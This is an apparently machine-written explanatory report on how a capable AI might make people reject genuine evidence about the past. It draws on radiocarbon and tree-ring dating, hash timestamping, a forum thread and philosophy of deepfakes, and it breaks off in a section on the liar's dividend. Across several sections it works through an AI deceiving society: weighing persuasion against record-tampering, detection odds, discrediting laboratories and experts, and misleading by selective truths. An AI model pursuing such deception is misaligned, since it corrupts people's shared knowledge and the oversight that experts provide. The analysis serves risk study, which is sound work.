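# Epistemic collapse: how a capable AI could make people distrust hard evidence about the past

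## How people know the past, and what makes some evidence hard to forge

Epistemic collapse is the loss of a society's shared ability to settle what is true, in this case about the past. The question here is whether a capable AI could make people reject evidence that nobody has managed to forge or alter. Much of the concern about AI and history is instead about forgery, such as invented photographs or altered archives.

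### Where knowledge of the past comes from

People know the past through living memory, which covers what they saw themselves, and through testimony from others, such as a grandmother, a teacher or a historian. They also use documents from the time, physical traces such as timber, bones and ice, and digital records, which are documents that don't depend on a particular piece of paper or film.

A person's memory covers only one lifetime and a few places. For everything else, people depend on each other. Lipton (1998), in *The Epistemology of Testimony*, gives events before one's birth as the obvious case, but adds that people know even their own birthday, or who their biological parents are, only with the help of others. A careful person could in principle check what others say. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out a standard objection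 that someone who wanted to establish for herself that testimony about history or medicine is generally reliable would have to confirm a great many facts, which most people have neither the time nor the means to do.

People also depend on testimony for what they know about documents and physical traces. Few have read a medieval charter or handled an ice core. They have read a report by someone who did, or more often a summary of such a report. For nearly everyone, a radiocarbon date is therefore also testimony, which comes from a laboratory and is passed on by a museum label or a textbook.

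Philosophers disagree about what entitles someone to believe a report, such as a laboratory's date for a sample. Reductionists, whose view goes back to David Hume, require positive reasons for thinking the speaker reliable, and those reasons can't rest on testimony themselves. Non-reductionists, who follow Thomas Reid, hold that a hearer may believe what she is told unless she has a "defeater", meaning a reason to think the report false or unreliable. On either view, she may stop believing the date if she loses her reasons for thinking laboratories reliable or is given a plausible defeater, even if nobody has touched the sample.

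Communities have long tried to make testimony more reliable. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Islamic scholars accepted a report of the Prophet's sayings and doings (a hadith) as authentic only if every link in its chain of transmitters was sound. The modern word for such a record is provenance, the documented history of where an item came from and what people did to it. But a chain of transmitters is reliable only if the people in it are, which is why evidence that does not depend on anyone's honesty is so valuable.

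### Radiocarbon dates and tree rings

Hard evidence is evidence that is very difficult to forge. Radiocarbon is a good example, because the difficulty comes from something other than faking one object.

Cosmic rays produce a radioactive form of carbon, carbon-14, in the upper atmosphere. Plants absorb it, and animals eat the plants. When an organism dies, it stops taking in carbon-14, and what it already holds decays at a known rate, halving roughly every 5,700 years, so a laboratory can estimate the time of death from what remains. The amount in the air has varied over time, so laboratories use a calibration curve to convert the raw estimate into a calendar date. Researchers build the curve from material they can date by other means. *The IntCal20 Northern Hemisphere radiocarbon age calibration curve (0-55 cal kBP)* (2020) covers the last 55,000 years, and tree rings supply much of its more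 recent part.

Outside the tropics, most trees add one ring a year, and the rings vary in width with growing conditions. Specialists match the ring patterns in living trees to overlapping patterns in old roof beams, then match the beams to buried trunks, which lets them count back year by year for centuries or millennia. However, if tree rings are used to calibrate radiocarbon dating, agreement between the two methods proves little, because the reasoning is circular.

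Sudden jumps in carbon-14 provide a way to check tree-ring dates. A burst of radiation from space raises the level all over the world at once, so the jump should appear in the ring for the same year everywhere. Büntgen, Wacker and colleagues (2018), in *Tree rings reveal globally coherent signature of cosmogenic radiocarbon events*, measured carbon-14 in 484 single rings from 44 tree-ring records on five continents. Thirty-four of the records covered 770 to 780 and showed a jump beginning in 774. The other ten covered 990 to 1000 and showed a smaller jump in 993. If the specialists who built one of these chronologies had miscounted by a single year, its jump would have appeared in the wrong ring. Five ice cores from Greenland and Antarctica show matching deviations in beryllium-10, another product of the same kind of radiation. Büntgen and colleagues caution that their result supports chronologies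 that combine many trees, but does not guarantee the year of a ring in any single tree.

A later team used the jump of 993 to date L'Anse aux Meadows in Newfoundland, the only confirmed Norse site in the Americas. Its age had been uncertain. Earlier estimates relied on the style of the buildings, a few artefacts, and the Icelandic sagas, oral histories written down only centuries afterwards. Older radiocarbon dates spread across the whole Viking Age and beyond. For *Evidence for European presence in the Americas in ad 1021*, Kuitems, Wallace and colleagues (2021) took three pieces of wood from different trees. Each had clean cuts from metal tools, which the Indigenous inhabitants did not make at the time, and each still had its outermost ring, just under the bark. The team located the jump in each piece and counted the rings outward to the edge. The best match for all three was a felling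 date of 1021. Some neighbouring years also passed the statistical test (1022 for every piece, and 1019 and 1020 for one of them), so the case for 1021 rests partly on all three pieces having the same best match. A laboratory in Groningen made most of the measurements; a second one, in Mannheim, made 12 of the 127 and found no significant difference.

A forger could not fake that date with fresh wood. He would need wood from three different trees, each with the right amount of carbon-14 in ring after ring and the jump in the right place. To move the jump itself to another year, he would have to alter timber and ice held by many institutions on several continents. Most of the difficulty comes from the number of separate records that the lie has to fit.

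Such cross-checks also catch honest mistakes. One team had proposed another jump, in 3372–3371 BCE, based on a single buried tree in China. Jull, Panyushkina and colleagues looked for it in wood from two other places, one of them the White Mountains in the United States, and did not find it (*Rapid 14C excursion at 3372-3371 BCE not observed at two different locations*, 2021).

Attaching a false story to a correct date is easier than forging isotopes. Radiocarbon gives the time at which an organism died, which may not be when people used the material. *Unexpected presence of 14C in inorganic pigment*, on the dating of paintings, notes that the date of a canvas or a wooden panel can differ by several years from that of the picture. A forger can make the difference as large as he likes by buying an older canvas. At L'Anse aux Meadows, the step from "these trees died in 1021" to "the Norse were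 here in 1021" depends on the tool marks, the places where archaeologists found the wood, and reasons for ruling out driftwood. The case for that step is good, but someone who wants to resist the conclusion will find it easier to attack than the radiocarbon measurements.

### Hashes, signatures and timestamps

Digital files lack the physical properties that make wood and paper useful to an investigator. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) started from the inventor's laboratory notebook. Its numbered, sewn-in pages make tampering hard to hide, and a notary or manager who regularly signs it acts as a witness. Haber and Stornetta observed that such methods assume that tampering leaves marks and that a trustworthy party has seen the document. Because anyone can alter a digital file without leaving a mark on the disk, they proposed dating the data itself, whatever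 the medium.

Their basic tool is the hash, a short number of fixed length computed from a file of any length. A hash must be easy to compute, and finding two different files with the same hash must be infeasible, so in practice any change to a file changes its hash. Starling Lab's *Authenticated Attributes* (2024) compares a hash to the numbered plastic seal on a lorry. The receiver checks the seal against a number that the shipper sent separately, and the check is worthless if the driver carries the only copy of the paperwork. Likewise, a hash protects a file only if a copy of the hash is kept where the file's holder cannot change it.

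A digital signature is a number showing that the holder of a secret key approved a particular file. The signer computes it with the secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If a news agency signs its statement that a photograph is fake, a reader can confirm that the statement came from the agency even when a stranger forwards it. If someone attaches the signature to a different statement, the check fails.

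A timestamp is proof that a file existed by a certain time. In the simplest version, a service receives the file's hash, adds the date and signs the result. The service could lie about the date, so Haber and Stornetta proposed two safeguards. The first is to link the certificates, so that each contains data from the one before. To insert a backdated document, the service would then have to fit it into certificates it has already issued to other people. The second is to let the document's hash select, in effect at random, a number of other users who must each sign and date it. A cheat would have to keep altering the document until its hash selected only accomplices. If half of all users were corrupt and the scheme required 60 witnesses, that would take about 2<sup>60</sup> attempts, or a billion billion.

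Publication is another safeguard, and a structure called a Merkle tree reduces how much has to be published. Suppose an archivist wants to timestamp four files: a photograph, the minutes of a meeting, a letter and a burial register.

1. She hashes each file and gets four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*.
2. She hashes the numbers in pairs. Writing H for the hash function, *P* = H(*a*, *b*) and *Q* = H(*c*, *d*).
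3. She hashes the two results together. *R* = H(*P*, *Q*) is the root of the tree.
4. She prints *R* in a newspaper on 1 March. Readers learn nothing from it about the contents of the files.

Twenty years later, someone claims that the letter is a recent invention. To check, a sceptic needs the letter, the two numbers *d* and *P*, the order in which to combine them, and an old copy of the newspaper. She hashes the letter to get *c*, combines *c* with *d* to get *Q*, combines *P* with *Q* to get *R*, and compares *R* with the printed value. If they match, the letter existed in exactly its present form by 1 March, because moving even a comma would change *c*, and therefore *Q* and *R*. She doesn't need to see the other three files or trust the archivist. To deceive her, a forger would have to find a different letter that leads to the same root, or replace the newspaper in every library that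 kept it.

Ralph Merkle used hash trees in 1980 for a directory of encryption keys. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta applied them to timestamping in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (1992), and proposed publishing the hash at the top of the tree in a newspaper. Checking one of *N* files against that hash takes about log<sub>2</sub>*N* additional hashes, or two for four files and about 20 for a million.

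The timestamp does not show whether the letter is true. In *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*, Haber and Stornetta claim only that a timestamped document "existed in exactly its current form" at the stated time. A letter full of lies on 1 March could still get a valid timestamp that day. A signature adds evidence of who approved the letter, but people sign false statements. The timestamp also doesn't show when someone wrote the letter, which may be far older. Haber and Stornetta treat a timestamp, in general, only as evidence against backdating. It rules out the possibility that someone made or altered the file after the stated time, but only while the published root remains available and the hash function remains sound, and cryptographic systems do sometimes fail.

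### Epistemic collapse and its two end states

Hard evidence can therefore be much harder to forge than to disbelieve. A person can reject the date of 1021 by supposing that the laboratories colluded or that someone planted the wood, and she can reject the newspaper's root because she doesn't know what a hash is. An AI trying to make people believe a false history might therefore leave the trees and newspapers alone and try to make people distrust them, as a commenter suggested in a 2024 forum exchange.

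Epistemic collapse would be the result of such an effort across a whole society. It happens when people no longer agree on what sort of evidence would settle a question about the past, or when they still agree but genuine evidence no longer corrects false beliefs. Ordinary error does not qualify, and neither does a dispute between historians who agree on what sort of find would settle it, even if the dispute lasts for decades.

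Other writers use "epistemic collapse" and similar phrases more broadly, several of them to mean a shrinking supply of knowledge. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, mean the narrowing of viewpoints when many people get their information from a few AI models with similar output. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, describe a feedback loop in which people hand their thinking to AI systems and developers train new systems on the poorer text that results. They present this as a minimal mathematical model that has not been validated. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) examines a related "knowledge collapse", in which AI replaces human effort and nobody replenishes the common stock of knowledge. All three papers describe something being lost or getting worse, whereas this report is about people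 not accepting evidence that is intact and available.

*The Missing Knowledge Layer in AI* (2026) uses "epistemic collapse" to mean the habit of treating a representation of the world as if it were the world. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes something closer to the meaning used here, "epistemic erosion", in which AI-generated content floods the channels people rely on until they can no longer tell fact from fiction. But that erosion comes from the combined effect of many small commercial decisions, while the threat model in this report involves an AI trying to promote a particular falsehood.

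A collapse could end in either of two nearly opposite conditions. One is general distrust, in which people conclude that anyone can fake anything and no longer let any evidence persuade them. Asked whether the Norse reached Newfoundland, they answer that nobody can know. The other is confident agreement on a false account. People still believe in evidence, cite it and teach it to their children, but they are sure that no Norse ship ever crossed the Atlantic, and they have a ready explanation for the wood that suggests one did.

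General distrust of evidence would be enough for someone who only wanted to escape an embarrassing record. It would not be enough for an AI that needed people to believe a specific false history, because people who trust nothing would not trust its account either. The AI would have to weaken confidence in the genuine evidence while keeping or building confidence in its own. This looks harder to do than spreading general distrust, and it would also be harder to detect. A survey of public trust in archives and laboratories would quickly show general distrust, but it might show nothing wrong in a society that had accepted a false history.

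## The argument that changing minds is easier than changing records

The comment that suggested this strategy was a reply to *timestamping through the Singularity*, an essay that proposed a plan for protecting records. It was posted on a web forum about reasoning and AI risk, whose index dates it to 28 February 2024 and gives the author only as throwaway918119127 (LessWrong, 2024). The essay drew little attention, with four comments and a slightly negative vote score of −2.

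### A plan to protect the record

The "Singularity" of the title is a hypothetical period in which AI systems become far more capable than people and events move too fast to predict. The author imagines that an AI in that period rewrites every piece of physical evidence from an earlier age, down to the microscopic level, for reasons nobody can now guess. Afterwards neither people nor other superintelligent systems could tell which evidence was real. The author calls this "the omphalos hypothesis made real". That hypothesis comes from the naturalist Philip Gosse, who argued in 1857 that God had made the Earth recently but with signs of great age, including fossils of animals that had never lived.

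The author's proposed defence is to timestamp as much as possible before such an AI exists. OpenTimestamps, a service released in 2016, collects hashes from its users, joins them in a Merkle tree and writes the root into Bitcoin's public ledger. The ledger serves the same purpose as the newspaper in the example of the archivist with four files. Its entries are linked much as Haber and Stornetta linked their certificates, but each entry also needs a number that computers can find only by trial and error. Someone who changed an old entry would have to repeat that search for it and for every later entry, while everyone else kept adding new ones.

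The author chose to protect Sci-Hub and Library Genesis, two unauthorised libraries with about 90 million journal articles and 7 million books between them. Volunteers share these collections through torrent files, which list the hashes of the pieces of a much larger dataset. The author downloaded these files, hashed them with two hash functions and timestamped the results. Timestamping the books themselves would have given stronger protection, but it would have come close to proving that the author had downloaded them, which would have been legally risky.

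The size of the collection is part of the defence, because a forger would need false books that produce the right hashes, read like real books and agree with the other books in the library. The author also wants the collection to cover a broad range of subjects, because nobody can know in advance which facts a future AI will try to change.

According to the essay, the plan works only if six conditions hold:

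1. Someone keeps "mining" Bitcoin (doing the trial-and-error search) on advanced hardware throughout the period. Otherwise an AI with far more computing power could rewrite the whole ledger.
2. Someone publishes and preserves the hashes of the torrent files.
3. The torrent files survive, because the hashes depend on quirks in the way people built them.
4. Someone keeps the contents of at least one torrent, about 100 gigabytes. The full collection is about a thousand times larger.
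5. The hash functions remain mostly unbroken.
6. Someone publishes and preserves the timestamp proofs, which link each file to the ledger.

All six conditions are about keeping data and computations intact. The essay mentions the future reader only briefly, in a remark that somebody will have to download a good part of the books and check that they match, using software that an AI might also have compromised.

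One commenter objected that an AI able to rewrite all physical evidence could also rewrite every copy of the ledger, since computers are physical objects. A reply suggested an exception if some people had left Earth and something such as a peace treaty kept the AI from physically altering their ships. Another argument in the thread was that a false history would look as credible as the true one only if it had as much computing work behind it. All of these arguments are still about the safety of the records.

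### The seventh condition and the pink unicorns

Another commenter liked the plan and suggested also aiming a laser carrying the data at several stars and listening for the echo. If this worked, data sent to a star 50 light years away would come back after 100 years. It would be very strong evidence, because no AI on Earth could have tampered with it in the meantime.

But the same commenter thought the list needed a seventh condition, that people who want the truth "will need the guts to accept" what the archive contains, even if it contradicts their ideas and memories of the past. The laser doesn't help with this, because people could still refuse to believe the echo.

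The commenter also predicted that superintelligent AIs would find it much easier to convince everyone of a false version of the past, perhaps while faking some evidence, than to find and subvert all the existing evidence. The AIs would therefore probably try persuasion first, and would have no need to alter the archive.

A thought experiment supports the prediction. Imagine living in the future, as confident of your memories and your general picture of the past as you are today. Out of curiosity you check the hashes and timestamps, open the archive and start to read. Pink unicorns are everywhere. The papers and books treat them as common animals that people see, study and film. The commenter offers two outcomes and asks which would be more common:

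- You decide that your whole idea of the past is wrong and relearn it from the archive, unicorns included.
- You decide that the archive is an elaborate hoax, post it online for a laugh and carry on as before.

The comment ends there, but the commenter clearly expects the second.

A careful, intelligent reader could reasonably choose the hoax. Everything she has learned implies that unicorns are imaginary, and she knows that people make hoaxes. But if the timestamp is sound, the hoaxer must have finished writing unicorns into a vast number of articles before March 2024, and the work involved makes a hoax less plausible. She could instead suppose that her software is faulty or that someone has broken the hash function. Whether she should depends on how probable each explanation seemed to her beforehand.

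The thought experiment also assumes that the AI has already succeeded, because it begins with a reader who is sure of the false past. It addresses whether the reader would keep that belief after consulting the archive, but gives no reason to think that an AI could plant the belief in the first place.

Unicorns are also an odd example, because they make the AI's task look harder than it would usually be and the reader's resistance to correction look stronger. Animals that common would have left bones, which the AI would have to remove or explain away. A lie about who fired first in a border clash would conflict with far fewer physical traces, so it should be easier to establish. It should also be easier to correct, because a reader could accept the archive's version without relearning everything else she knows.

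### The argument in premises

Stated in full, the argument has seven premises:

1. An AI wants people to believe a false account of some past event.
2. A record of the event affects what people believe only if someone finds it and believes it.
3. Altering every relevant record without anyone noticing would be very costly.
4. The AI could convince enough people for its purpose.
5. The people it had convinced would mostly reject the genuine records if they came across them.
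6. Convincing people would cost the AI less than altering the records, counting the risk of discovery in both cases.
7. The AI takes the cheaper route.

It follows that the AI would try persuasion first and might never touch the records.

Premises 1 and 7 are assumptions about the AI that define the threat, and someone who doubts that any AI would have such a goal can reject the argument at the start. Premise 2 is nearly true by definition, but it covers only human belief. A land registry's software acts on what the register contains whether or not anyone believes it, so an AI that wanted to own a field would still have to alter the record.

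Premises 3 to 6 are empirical. Of these, premise 3 has the best support, at least for events that left traces in many places, as the work on tree rings and ice cores shows. Its support is much weaker for an event recorded only in one file on one server.

Premises 4 and 5 are in tension, because the fourth requires people to change their minds fairly easily and the fifth requires their new beliefs to last. Someone who drops a belief after talking to an AI for an evening might return to it after reading the archive. Both premises can still be true, for example if the AI stays in touch and answers each new doubt, or if people cling to an account because everyone around them shares it. But evidence that AI systems are persuasive supports only the fourth premise, and it may even count against the fifth if a truthful AI could use the same skill to change people's minds back.

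Parts of the argument are much older than the forum thread. In 1921 Bertrand Russell pointed out that the world could logically have come into existence five minutes ago, with people who "remembered" a past that never happened. Russell's version included false memories as well as the kind of false physical evidence that Gosse had described in rocks.

George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949) comes closer to the seventh condition. Its hero, Winston Smith, rewrites old newspapers for the ruling Party. He once held a photograph proving that three men had confessed to crimes they could not have committed. After his arrest, his interrogator, O'Brien, gets him to agree that the past exists only in records and human memories, and claims that the Party controls both. By the end, Winston believes that he invented the photograph. However, Orwell's Party changes both records and minds, and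 both take a lot of effort. It employs a large staff to alter the records, and it tortures prisoners one at a time to change their minds. The forum comment instead claims that persuasion alone could work well enough to make most of the rewriting unnecessary.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for something like premise 4 in *Superintelligence* (2014), where social manipulation is one of six abilities that could give an AI a decisive advantage. But his examples are of an AI recruiting human supporters or talking its keepers into releasing it. Persuading a few keepers once is a much smaller task than changing what a society believes about its past.

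### Comparing the costs

Suppose that 1,000 independent records contradict the false account, and that altering any one of them carries a 1% chance of exposing the tampering. The chance of altering them all unnoticed is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. For an even chance of success, the AI would have to reduce the risk to about 0.07% per record.

The result depends heavily on the two numbers chosen, and nobody has measured either. The table gives the chance of altering every record unnoticed for several combinations of the two.

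| Risk of exposure per record | 1,000 records | 100,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.00004 | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 0.37 | practically zero |
| 0.01% | 0.90 | 0.00005 |
| 0.001% | 0.99 | 0.37 |

A very careful AI could therefore alter 1,000 records with little risk, although altering 100,000 would still be dangerous. The number of separate custodians matters even more than the AI's care. If ten companies store all 1,000 records, and the AI runs a 1% risk at each company rather than at each record, its chance of success rises to 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 90%. In this calculation, extra copies held by the same custodian add almost no protection.

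Persuading a majority, unlike altering every record, doesn't require success every time. Suppose that an AI has a 55% chance of convincing each of 10,000 people, independently. It will convince about 5,500, and the chance that it convinces fewer than half is negligible. With more people, a majority becomes even more certain, whereas altering every record gets harder as the number of records grows.

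Persuasion may also be cheap. If we assume that a conversation costs one cent in computing, one conversation with each of eight billion people would cost $80 million. A hundred conversations each would cost $8 billion, which some governments and companies could afford. This estimate doesn't account for the harder task of getting people to listen.

But this comparison overstates the advantage of persuasion. It assumes that one exposed forgery ruins the AI's plan, while surviving true records do no harm because people ignore them. If the public ignores genuine records, it may also ignore an archivist who announces that someone has tampered with hers. Suppose the public would believe only one such announcement in twenty. The effective risk per record then falls from 1% to 0.05%, and the chance of altering all 1,000 records without serious consequences rises from about 0.004% to about 61%. When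 people stop listening to archivists, both methods become easier, and the advantage of persuasion shrinks.

Persuasion has a disadvantage when a falsehood must last. Once an AI has altered a record, the remaining risk is that someone later notices the change. An AI that relies on persuasion leaves every record in place, and any of them could discredit the false account in any future year. Suppose that each of the 1,000 records has a one in 10,000 chance per year of reaching someone who believes it and convinces the public. The false account then has about a 90% chance of surviving the first year, a 37% chance of surviving ten years and less than a 1% chance of surviving fifty. These figures are invented, like the others, but they show that a small yearly risk adds up. Persuasion is most attractive to an AI that needs people to believe a falsehood for a few months, for instance until an election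 has been held or a treaty signed. An AI that wanted a permanent false history would have to keep persuading people, or reduce the yearly risk by making the records hard to find.

### Objections

Someone might reply that minds are as numerous and varied as records. People speak thousands of languages, distrust different things and in some places hardly use computers. An argument that convinces one person may make another suspicious. An AI that tailored its story to each listener would risk exposure whenever two of them talked. Telling everyone the same story would avoid that risk but convince fewer people. A persuasion campaign could therefore be discovered too, and premise 6 should include that risk. The variety of minds is less of an obstacle if the AI needs to convince only a majority, since it can ignore the people who are hardest to persuade.

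Rival AI systems could cause it more trouble. If several capable systems exist and at least one has a reason to defend the true account, that one could search the archives, find the records that nobody reads and explain them to anyone who asks. This would raise the chance that a surviving record reaches someone who believes it, which is the yearly risk in the calculation above. A truthful system could cite real evidence that holds up when checked, but a lying one could choose whichever story was most appealing, so it is unclear which would have the advantage.

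Rivals might also fail to help. Some would have no interest in the event, and others might promote false accounts of their own, which could leave people believing none of them. The forum comment also predicts that the AIs would "probably" convince themselves, but it doesn't explain how. If systems learn from text that other systems have written, a falsehood could spread among them until every AI a person consulted repeated it sincerely. Comparing their answers would then reveal no disagreement, and there would be no lie to detect.

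An AI that could rewrite all matter might find both methods so easy that premise 7 would no longer help predict which it would choose. It could do both, altering the few records most likely to change people's minds and persuading people to disregard the rest. The commenter allows for this by mentioning some faked evidence. Doing both also seems most sensible for a weaker AI, because a handful of alterations carries little risk (0.99<sup>5</sup> is about 95%) and removes the evidence that would be hardest to explain away.

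This objection shifts the argument towards less powerful systems. The AI in the essay needs a degree of control over matter that no existing technology comes close to providing, while an AI that persuades people only needs to talk to them, which AI systems already do on a large scale. If the argument is right, shared knowledge of the past would be in danger long before any AI could fake a tree ring, and a defence built only for the essay's scenario would come too late and would protect physical records rather than people's beliefs about the past.

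### Three strengths of the claim

How worrying the argument is depends on how many people the AI could convince, and which ones. The commenter writes of convincing "us all", but the argument doesn't require the AI to convince everyone.

The weak claim is that an AI could convince many people, perhaps a tenth of a country, of a false account. This is easy to accept because human propagandists have done as much without AI. AI would mainly make such propaganda cheaper, so more groups could spread it about more events. A tenth of a country can keep a dispute going for decades, but this is not epistemic collapse if genuine evidence still settles the question for everyone else.

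The middle claim is that an AI could convince most people. That would be enough to change what schools teach and what voters assume, and it is the version that the calculation with 10,000 people describes. It is also much harder to establish, because a majority usually includes people who started out believing the true account, have no grievance against the institutions that support it, and keep hearing it from friends and newspapers. A result obtained with volunteers in a single conversation would have to hold for these people too, and last as long as the AI needed it to.

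The strong claim is that an AI could convince the experts too, including the people who measure the carbon in the wood. Persuasion loses its mathematical advantage over altering records if the AI has to convince every expert. If 1,000 specialists could each expose the lie, and the AI had a 99% chance of convincing each one independently, its chance of convincing them all would be 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 0.00004, the same as for altering the records. Specialists can also measure the samples again. An AI could feed them false measurements through their instruments, but that would be a form of tampering with records.

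An AI might not need the strong claim to be true if most people have stopped trusting the specialists. The specialists could keep making accurate measurements, but hardly anyone outside the field would act on the results. If most people still defer to specialists, however, a few hundred stubborn dendrochronologists could undo everything the AI had achieved with the public. The middle claim therefore depends on the public continuing to distrust experts, and an AI with a long-term plan would have more reason to attack the reputation of the laboratories than to argue with the people who work in them.

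## How the possibility of forgery weakens genuine evidence

Genuine evidence loses force when people start to think that someone could have faked it. This can happen even if nobody tampers with the evidence or produces a fake. Probability theory shows how large the loss can be.

### A calculation for one piece of evidence

Bayes' rule describes how far new evidence should change a person's mind. In its odds form, it reads:

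odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Odds of 3 to 1 in favour of a claim mean that it is three times as likely to be true as false. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence if the claim is false)

The second probability, *f*, is the chance that the evidence would exist even if the claim were false, whether through forgery, a hoax or an honest mistake. The first probability can't be more than 1, so the likelihood ratio can't be more than 1/*f*. If a woman thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that she would be looking at a particular photograph of an event even if the event had never happened, the photograph can multiply her odds that it happened by at most 100, however sharp it is.

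Suppose she opens an old archive that contradicts what she has always believed, like the one with the pink unicorns. Beforehand, she put the odds that its version of events was true at 1 to 1,000,000. She trusts the timestamps and thinks there is only a one in a billion chance that such an archive would exist if its version were false, so *f* = 10<sup>-9</sup>. At best, her odds become 10<sup>-6</sup> × 10<sup>9</sup>, or 1,000 to 1 in favour, and she should accept what she has read.

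Then someone convinces her that forgers broke the hash functions years ago, and she raises *f* to 1 in 100. The archive can now multiply her odds by only 100, which leaves them at 1 to 10,000. She should reject it. The files, hashes and timestamps are the same as before, but her new belief about forgery has reduced the odds by a factor of ten million.

Few people could estimate *f* accurately enough for such a case. An *f* of one in a million would leave the reader with even odds, while one in a billion would leave odds of 1,000 to 1, and hardly anyone has an intuitive sense of the difference between probabilities that small.

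Evidence can make a claim more likely than not only if *f* is smaller than the prior odds. Distrust therefore does the most damage to surprising evidence. If the reader had thought the archive's version was as likely to be true as false, an *f* of 1 in 100 would still have left her at 100 to 1 in favour. She might hardly notice her distrust in daily life, where most evidence confirms what she expects. It would matter when a record contradicted something she already believed, and those are the records an AI promoting a false history would need her to doubt.

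Such an AI could change both numbers by making the true account seem unlikely beforehand and making forgery seem common. The table gives the best odds that a genuine record could then produce.

| Belief before seeing the record | *f* = 1 in 10,000 | *f* = 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| True account as likely as not | 10,000 to 1 in favour | 100 to 1 in favour |
| 100 to 1 against the true account | 100 to 1 in favour | even |

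Either change alone leaves the reader fairly sure of the truth. Together they leave her with no idea.

### When distrust is reasonable

People should sometimes raise *f*. A forgery requires someone with both a motive and the means. Suppose there is a 1 in 50 chance that somebody would want to fake a video of a certain mayor taking a bribe. If that person had a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding in 1995, *f* was 1 in 50,000. If the chance of succeeding is now 1 in 2, *f* is 1 in 100, and a viewer who trusts the video as much as she would have in 1995 is making a mistake. *Real Fakes*, a philosophical paper on online misinformation, argues that fakes can also remove a belief's "warrant", the quality that makes a true belief count as knowledge. A viewer who believes a genuine video might then be right only by luck.

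People's poor record at spotting fakes is another reason for caution. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a 2025 review, cites research in which people did no better than chance at telling real videos from deepfakes (realistic fakes made with machine learning) and overestimated their ability to do so. Someone who can't tell the difference shouldn't trust or dismiss an unsourced video based on how real it looks.

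Someone induces distrust when they raise *f* without giving a reason that bears on the evidence in question. Better video generators make it easier to fake the video of the mayor's bribe, but they don't help anyone fake the carbon-14 in the Norse timber from Newfoundland. A person who concludes that anything is easy to fake because videos are has no good reason to doubt the timber.

An AI can induce distrust with true statements as well as false ones. It could tell someone about every forgery that investigators discovered this year and leave out the far larger number of records they checked and found genuine. It could also tell her falsely that the hash functions are broken. If she has good reason to trust the AI, it may be reasonable for her to believe it, and her distrust would then be reasonable even though the AI induced it. Advice to think carefully wouldn't help her much, because the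 mistake is in what she was told.

### What recordings are worth once people can fake them

Philosophers disagree about how much harm deepfakes do to knowledge. In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, Fallis (2020) argues that deepfakes reduce how much information videos carry to viewers. He uses the philosopher Brian Skyrms's account, in which a signal carries information about an event to the extent that receiving it changes the event's probability. A video that would exist whether or not the event happened carries no information about it. People trusted video partly because faking it took time and money, as Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) explains.

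The possibility of forgery reduces the value of genuine evidence without eliminating it, and the reduction may be small. In *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, Atencia-Linares (2022) accepts that deepfakes might make false positives more common but argues, drawing on models of animal signalling, that the threat could still be negligible. An animal can benefit from heeding alarm calls even if some are false, as long as false alarms are rare enough or fleeing does it little harm.

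Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, is more worried about losing the support that recordings give to testimony. Recordings can correct testimony. Richard Nixon denied for months in 1974 that he had known in advance about the Watergate cover-up, and he resigned within weeks of handing over a tape on which he ordered the CIA to interfere in the FBI's inquiry. Even when nobody plays them, recordings also give witnesses a reason to be honest and careful, because witnesses know that a phone may have captured the scene. Rini thinks this second effect matters more.

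Rini predicts a series of "backstop crises", public rows over whether an important recording is real. She imagines Nixon responding to the "smoking gun" tape by claiming that software had imitated his voice. Even if most people didn't believe him, they would have seen that someone can plausibly dispute such a tape, and would start to wonder about the next one. Eventually, recordings would have no more authority than paintings. Rini once saw a painting of a temple in Sicily that didn't match her memory of it, and a photograph showed her that the painter had rearranged the view. The photograph could settle the matter because she didn't have to take the photographer's word for it.

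People have known for decades that photographs can be altered, and they still mostly trust each other's word. Rini gives two reasons why deepfakes may do more damage to trust. Video grips people more than still pictures do, perhaps because it feels more like reality. Also, asking for a second recording used to be a good test of the first, but deepfake software can quickly produce a matching fake.

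*Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* (Habgood-Coote, 2023) disputes that deepfakes will have terrible effects on how people gain knowledge, that they are unprecedented, and that the solutions must be technological. Habgood-Coote argues that people who learned from videos were already relying on those who design cameras, edit film and publish it, and on the rules those people follow, whereas Rini supposes they weren't relying on anyone. News photographers, for example, mostly don't alter their pictures, because their profession punishes it. Deepfakes break such rules, but so do misleading edits and clips shown out of context, which are much older. Habgood-Coote therefore thinks, as Fallis does, that the loss is one of degree. Even if recordings became just another form of testimony, people could still check different sources against each other. How well this works if one forger controls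 many of the sources is a question for a later section.

Some historical evidence supports this view. In 1869, after the trial of a man who sold photographs of ghosts, a New York newspaper asked who could trust photographs anymore. In 1871, Eugène Appert sold pictures of atrocities by the Paris Commune, which he had assembled from photographs of street scenes, posed actors and other people's heads. American newspapers kept printing retouched and composite pictures for decades. Trust recovered partly because press photographers came to treat faking as unprofessional, and "fake" changed from a neutral trade word into an insult.

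A society can therefore recover from widespread faking, but the recovery was slow and depended on trusted professions and newspapers to enforce the rule. Habgood-Coote's argument gives us reason to think deepfakes alone are less likely to cause epistemic collapse, but it is less reassuring if an AI is also trying to discredit the people who maintain the practice.

### Experiments on the liar's dividend

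Law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a person gains by calling genuine evidence fake. The Brennan Center's *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar’s Dividend* summarises their theory that people find false claims of fakery more persuasive as they learn how realistic deepfakes have become. If they are right, public warnings about deepfakes have a downside, because they can raise *f* for genuine videos too.

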